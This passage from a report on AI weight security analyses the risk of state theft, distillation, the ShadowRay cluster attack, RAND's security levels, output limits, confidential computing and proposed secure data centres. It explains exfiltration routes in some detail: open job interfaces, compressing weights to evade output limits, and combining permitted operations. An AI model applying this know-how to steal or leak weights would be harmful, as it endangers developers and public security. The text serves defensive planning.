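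The second premise is true by definition of what RAND intended, since SL4 is the first level meant to withstand state operations of this kind. It is less certain that SL3 would fail in practice, because RAND's experts disagreed about that. If those who thought the SL3 measures sufficient are right, the premise is false in practice and the argument fails.

Anthropic's complaint about access would weaken only the third premise, which depends on the ratings. The argument about Anthropic hardly depends on that premise, because the company has said directly that its safeguards do not cover the attackers in question. This would remain true even if RAND had misjudged the company's level. The case against OpenAI depends much more on the two anonymous sources, Rosen, and Anthropic's remark about the whole industry.

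None of this shows that a theft has taken place. The December accounts describe a vulnerability, and the contractors in April got access to a model but not to its weights. But the lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that the companies are safe.

### Whether a state would need the weights

A state that could steal the weights might still choose an easier route, such as distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Distillation requires no break-in, only many queries through accounts that look ordinary. RAND's experts gave it low scores in 2024, no higher than 2 out of 5 for standard state operations. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has accused seven labs based in China, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of running distillation campaigns since February 2026. If the accusation is right, attempts have become common, but it does not establish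 how much the resulting models improved.

Distillation may also become cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers at the security company Xint found in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations so that a model can continue them. The flaw let the researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another. These traces are valuable for distillation because they contain the steps a model took to reach its answer, which an imitator would otherwise have to guess.

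Anthropic hides those steps as a defence. It gives users a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model also paraphrases much of what Fable 5 writes between tool calls. To test the defences, the company trained other models on real transcripts. With the defences on, those models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, while the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to get around them.

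Cheap distillation gives some attackers less reason to steal a model's weights. A lab that wants to catch up commercially may be content with a good imitation, but someone who wants the exact model, with no developer able to cut off access, still needs the weights. Distillation also doesn't work on a model that outsiders cannot query. According to thezvi, Anthropic has such a model, called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company intends to use only internally.

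Anthropic gives three reasons why weight security will get harder. First, better defences against distillation could make theft more likely, because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as Anthropic checks customers more strictly and makes its models harder to imitate. Second, new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, which creates more places to attack. Third, AI is improving attackers' skills faster than companies are improving their defences.

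Research methods are also a target, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found them harder to guard than weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Individual discoveries can matter too. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that unpublished findings by leading AI companies threaten existing encryption. A spy who obtained such a finding could use it without having the model that produced it.

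A company that guards only its weights could therefore still lose much of its lead. But methods don't fully replace weights, because a thief who has only the methods must still pay for the computing power to train a model. Some measures, such as giving fewer employees access to sensitive systems, protect both weights and methods.

### What stronger security would cost

Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict what employees can see. Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. Researchers would have to wait for permissions, work without convenient tools and share less with colleagues.

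A company that accepts these costs alone may fall behind competitors that do not. This is the best argument for Neuberger's view that the labs should have to do more, because a rule for all of them would remove much of the disadvantage. Labs in countries without such a rule would still have an advantage, although they would find it harder to steal from the companies that followed it. Rosen wants the US government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, which companies cannot easily buy.

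Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had chosen to delay pretraining, the longest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks may be enough to fix known weaknesses but is very unlikely to be enough to reach SL4, which depends on purpose-built hardware. Models that Anthropic has already trained will benefit only if the company extends the improvements to them.

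## Proposals for hardening training and serving clusters

A company that met RAND's SL2 benchmark should have found an opening like the one exploited in ShadowRay before an intruder used it. At SL3, its weights should have been hard to copy even after a break-in. Both levels rely mostly on careful use of ordinary technology. SL4 and SL5 need specialized hardware and buildings, and in 2026 several groups published designs for them.

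### ShadowRay against the benchmarks

RAND's deadlines for updating production systems shorten with each level, from up to a month at SL1 to 21 days at SL2 and seven days for critical fixes at SL3. They would not have helped the victims of ShadowRay, who had no patch to install. The deadlines would also not protect a model's weights if engineers ran Ray on the machines that hold them and left its job interface open to the internet.

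RAND's scoring rule puts defences against incorrect configuration in SL1, but the only configuration measure in that benchmark is a screen lock for idle computers. SL1 also requires access control for the weights. Read strictly, that requirement rules out keeping weights on an open cluster, but it does not help a company that hasn't noticed its cluster is open.

SL2 requires the security team to monitor critical configurations continuously and to search for weaknesses in its own systems instead of waiting for vendors' patches. This should reveal Ray's open interface if the team counts Ray's settings as critical and does not rely on a scanner that skips disputed flaws. Staff must also use the internal network or a VPN, and a hardware security key, when they work with code that can read the weights. To comply, the company would have had to put a login in front of Ray.

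SL3 assumes that an attacker gets in, perhaps through an engineer's browser. Programs that read the weights may contain only a minimum of well-established external code, and the machines that store the weights may not run less secure applications. An intruder who controlled Ray would then be on a machine that does not store the weights. At SL4 the company also keeps a list of permitted programs. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail the review for that list because they depend on so much other software, so the company would have to secure them at great effort or write its own.

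SL3 also requires automatic alerts for unusual traffic, such as very long connections. The 22-hour connection in the second Ray campaign should have triggered one. But monitoring that works in corporate networks may be infeasible at the data rates of AI clusters, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. Output limits avoid this problem because they slow copying even if nobody notices the intruder.

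### Three ways to give staff access

At SL3 even authorized employees cannot open the weights as an ordinary file. RAND suggests three ways for them to work instead.

**Certified functions.** Staff use a few narrow functions that the security team has judged hard to abuse. For a finished model, the function takes text and returns text. For further training, one function runs inputs through the model and returns the results of its final layer, and another carries corrections, called gradients, back through the model. The security team has to consider what a user could learn from many calls, not just one, because someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight.

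One proposal is to let researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, but to strictly limit how much data the server can send out. This suits exploratory work, where researchers can't know in advance which functions they will need.

In an isolated room or network, researchers can run any code and see unlimited results, but the computers have no outside connections and no storage device may enter or leave. RAND thinks this suits the most flexible work, though it costs more and is harder to scale. Its security relies on people being unable to carry much information out in their heads or on paper.

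RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the output-limited servers, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to make copies of the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy. Popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings fits none of the three arrangements, because it reads the full weights. Much of the burden of SL3 would therefore fall on researchers, who would have to rebuild their tools or move their work into the isolated room.

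### How much an output limit slows a thief

A model of 1 TB contains 8 × 10¹² bits. An open link of 10 gigabits per second could carry it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. RAND's example limits would stretch this to months or decades:

| Route out | Data allowed | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open link | 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| One researcher's quota (SL3) | 1 GB a month | 1,000 months | 100 months |
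| 50 colluding accounts (SL3) | 50 GB a month | 20 months | 2 months |
| Ceiling of 1 percent a year (SL3) | 10 GB a year | 100 years | 10 years |
| Ceiling of 5 percent a year (SL4) | 50 GB a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| Isolated network (SL5) | 50 GB a month | 20 months | 2 months |

The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its file size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that weights can be compressed at least sixteenfold with little loss if the thief is willing to do some work to restore them. At that ratio, 1 TB becomes about 63 GB, so the last column does not show the worst case.

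RAND's examples are also inconsistent with each other. Fifty quotas of 1 GB a month add up to 600 GB a year, which is 60 times the 1 percent ceiling for a 1 TB model. RAND also describes a server that sends out 400 KB an hour and says researchers could read only about 100 bits per second from it. The correct figure is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, so RAND may have confused the two units. At that speed, a researcher would need more than three months to use up one month's 1 GB quota.

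The SL5 allowance is even stranger because it is twelve times as large as the SL4 example for the same model. This is partly because several people must review anything that leaves the SL5 network, whereas the SL4 figure covers continuous connections. The two allowances would be equal for a 12 TB model. A company should calculate its limits from the size of its own model instead of copying these numbers.

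RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. The argument for them, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) puts it, is that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker cannot steal more than 10 GB, whatever method they use. The defender does not need to know which zero-days the attacker has.

The best argument against such a limit is that it would allow too little output for a popular service's customers. An allowance of 50 GB a year is about 137 MB a day. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or roughly 30 KB, so the allowance would serve about 4,600 people. Popular AI services have many millions of users. A company could run more copies of the model, each with its own limit, but an attacker who got into twenty of them could take a different 5 percent from each and have the whole model within a year.

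Both sides could be right if they have different systems in mind. A strict limit is practical for a research server with fifty users but nearly impossible for a mass-market chatbot, at least if text is sent uncompressed. Text compresses much better than weights, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* uses this to argue for stricter limits. In the paper's most extreme proposal, the strongest model only answers short questions from a weaker one, which writes the full reply. Customers would get less of the strong model's ability, so this is easier to justify for a dangerous model than for an ordinary one.

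Companies can use other checks alongside a limit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends strong identity checks and a rule that every message leaving the server must answer one that came in.

At SL4 the limit covers every connection to the weights and can be enforced by hardware as simple as a low-capacity cable. An intruder who controlled all the cluster's software would still need physical access to replace the cable.

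### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt them before it can use them. Anyone who controls the machine at that point may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing protects the weights during use with a trusted execution environment, a compartment inside the chip that is isolated from the rest of the machine, so that even the operating system and administrators cannot read it. The compartment can also issue an attestation, a signed statement identifying its hardware and the code it is running. The owner of the weights checks this statement before releasing them to the compartment.

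A paper by Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, and Anthropic sets out design principles for serving models this way and treats users' data and the weights separately. Pattern Labs says the paper goes beyond the brief directions in RAND's report.

RAND's directions for SL4 require the compartment to create the key to the weights itself and never release it. The compartment may run only code audited and signed in advance, and that code may return only the model's answer. The restriction on code is the most important of these requirements against an attack like ShadowRay, because a compartment that accepted any program, as Ray does, would also accept one written to copy the weights.

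RAND also requires protection against physical attack, which confidential computing on GPUs did not offer in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues report in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) that this gap remains. Chip makers still exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected compartment in a separate processor to isolate their memory. A technician bribed by a spy agency could therefore be a danger even when the software is flawless. Guards and locked racks reduce this risk, but a company that rents computing power has to trust someone else to provide them.

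More subtly, an attacker may get data out by combining several permitted operations that are each harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. One is a research design called Ascend-CC, in which the AI chip controls its own memory and checks that operations run in an approved order. The other is to merge many small operations into larger blocks and verify each block as a whole, which needs no help from the chip maker but complicates the software. Changes to the chips take years because engineers have to include them before a design goes to the factory.

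### Three designs for secure data centres

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project with about 100 people on its technical side, produced the standard by Thiergart and colleagues. The acknowledged contributors, who do not necessarily endorse all of it, include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. The first draft is dated March 2026 and came out in May. Guo and Tomlinson wrote the draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) for NIST, the US standards agency, which published it in July as SP 800-239. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) followed in August.

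| | SL5 Task Force | RAND's inference data centres | NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Develop, train and use models within a company | Run models that are already trained | Prepare the ground for security guidelines |
| Main demands | No outside network; weights in enclaves that run only signed code; shielded buildings | Strict partitions; one-way data links; mathematical proof that key parts work correctly | Separate zones for computing, storage, access and management |
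| Main costs | No interactive coding beside the weights; constant vetting; hardware planned years ahead | Fixed software; little connectivity; few people on site | Depend on the later guidelines |
| Left open | Size of the output limit; training across sites; adequate vetting | Training; most commercial uses | Buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff |

RAND says that the inference data centres in its 2026 design can be built today with proven technology. When it said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, it was considering a company's whole work with a model, including training, research and a public service. It thought that standard products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined state. The 2026 design leaves out training and most connectivity. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, where users may accept software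 that hardly ever changes. The design is good evidence that a narrow form of SL5 is within reach, but much weaker evidence that an AI company could run its main business that way.

In their March slide deck *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) similarly concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside". They suggest treating the building more like a factory, with custom equipment, fixed software and hardly any staff. Ray is close to the opposite of that approach, since its users value it for running almost anything.

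The task force tries to keep more of that freedom. Its weight enclaves sit inside a larger isolated network, where AI models can run experiments in confined environments without direct access to the weights. The design is mainly for a company whose models do most of its AI research. Such a company would depend less on income from outside customers, so a tight output limit would hurt it less. Engineers could reduce the traffic further by removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. How tight the limit should be is still undecided.

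People may be harder to secure than machines. The task force sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity and rescreens the people in the most sensitive ones every 13 months. Only these people may enter the protected areas without an escort, and they must always go in pairs. But private companies cannot investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is good enough. They also ask whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify its buildings.

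NIST's draft is the least ambitious of the three and the most relevant to ShadowRay. It builds on a model of supercomputers in which users log in through an access zone and job schedulers run in a separate management zone. An open Ray cluster lets outsiders submit jobs without passing through any access zone. A European specification similarly restricts access to authorized users and bans remote logins to the most powerful accounts, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

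NIST's document is voluntary, and public comments on it closed on 25 September 2026. More standards are coming. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on data centre security lists a talk on a RAND standard for SL3, which would suit far more companies than SL5.

### Training across isolated sites

Secure inference data centres protect a model only after it arrives. A spy could copy the weights from the training cluster before then, so training needs similar protection. Training is much harder to isolate when it takes place at several sites.

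When several sites train one model together, they normally must exchange gradients regularly. A full set of gradients contains one number for every weight, so a link fast enough for these exchanges is also fast enough to exfiltrate the weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore confine each weight enclave to one building and forbid direct network links between enclaves. Any data above the output limit must be moved on encrypted physical media.

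The task force acknowledges that this could make training across sites infeasible. It describes a speculative form of reinforcement learning in which couriers would carry gradients between sites once a day. If the sites would otherwise synchronize every ten seconds, to use an invented figure, exchanges would fall from 8,640 a day to one, and the training method would have to tolerate very stale information. The alternatives are to train everything in one very large building or to trust encrypted long-distance links. The task force has not settled whether such links could withstand an attack by a top state operation.

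The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that if companies continue on their present course, SL5 will probably arrive after AI has begun to automate AI research. The target date is in doubt partly because nobody knows whether suitable chips will be available in time.

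All three documents describe designs, and none shows that anyone has built such a data centre in full. RAND's next steps are detailed design and prototyping. Evidence for a company's claim to have adopted one of these designs would include a finished facility, chips that pass isolation tests, and results from outside experts who attacked each layer separately.
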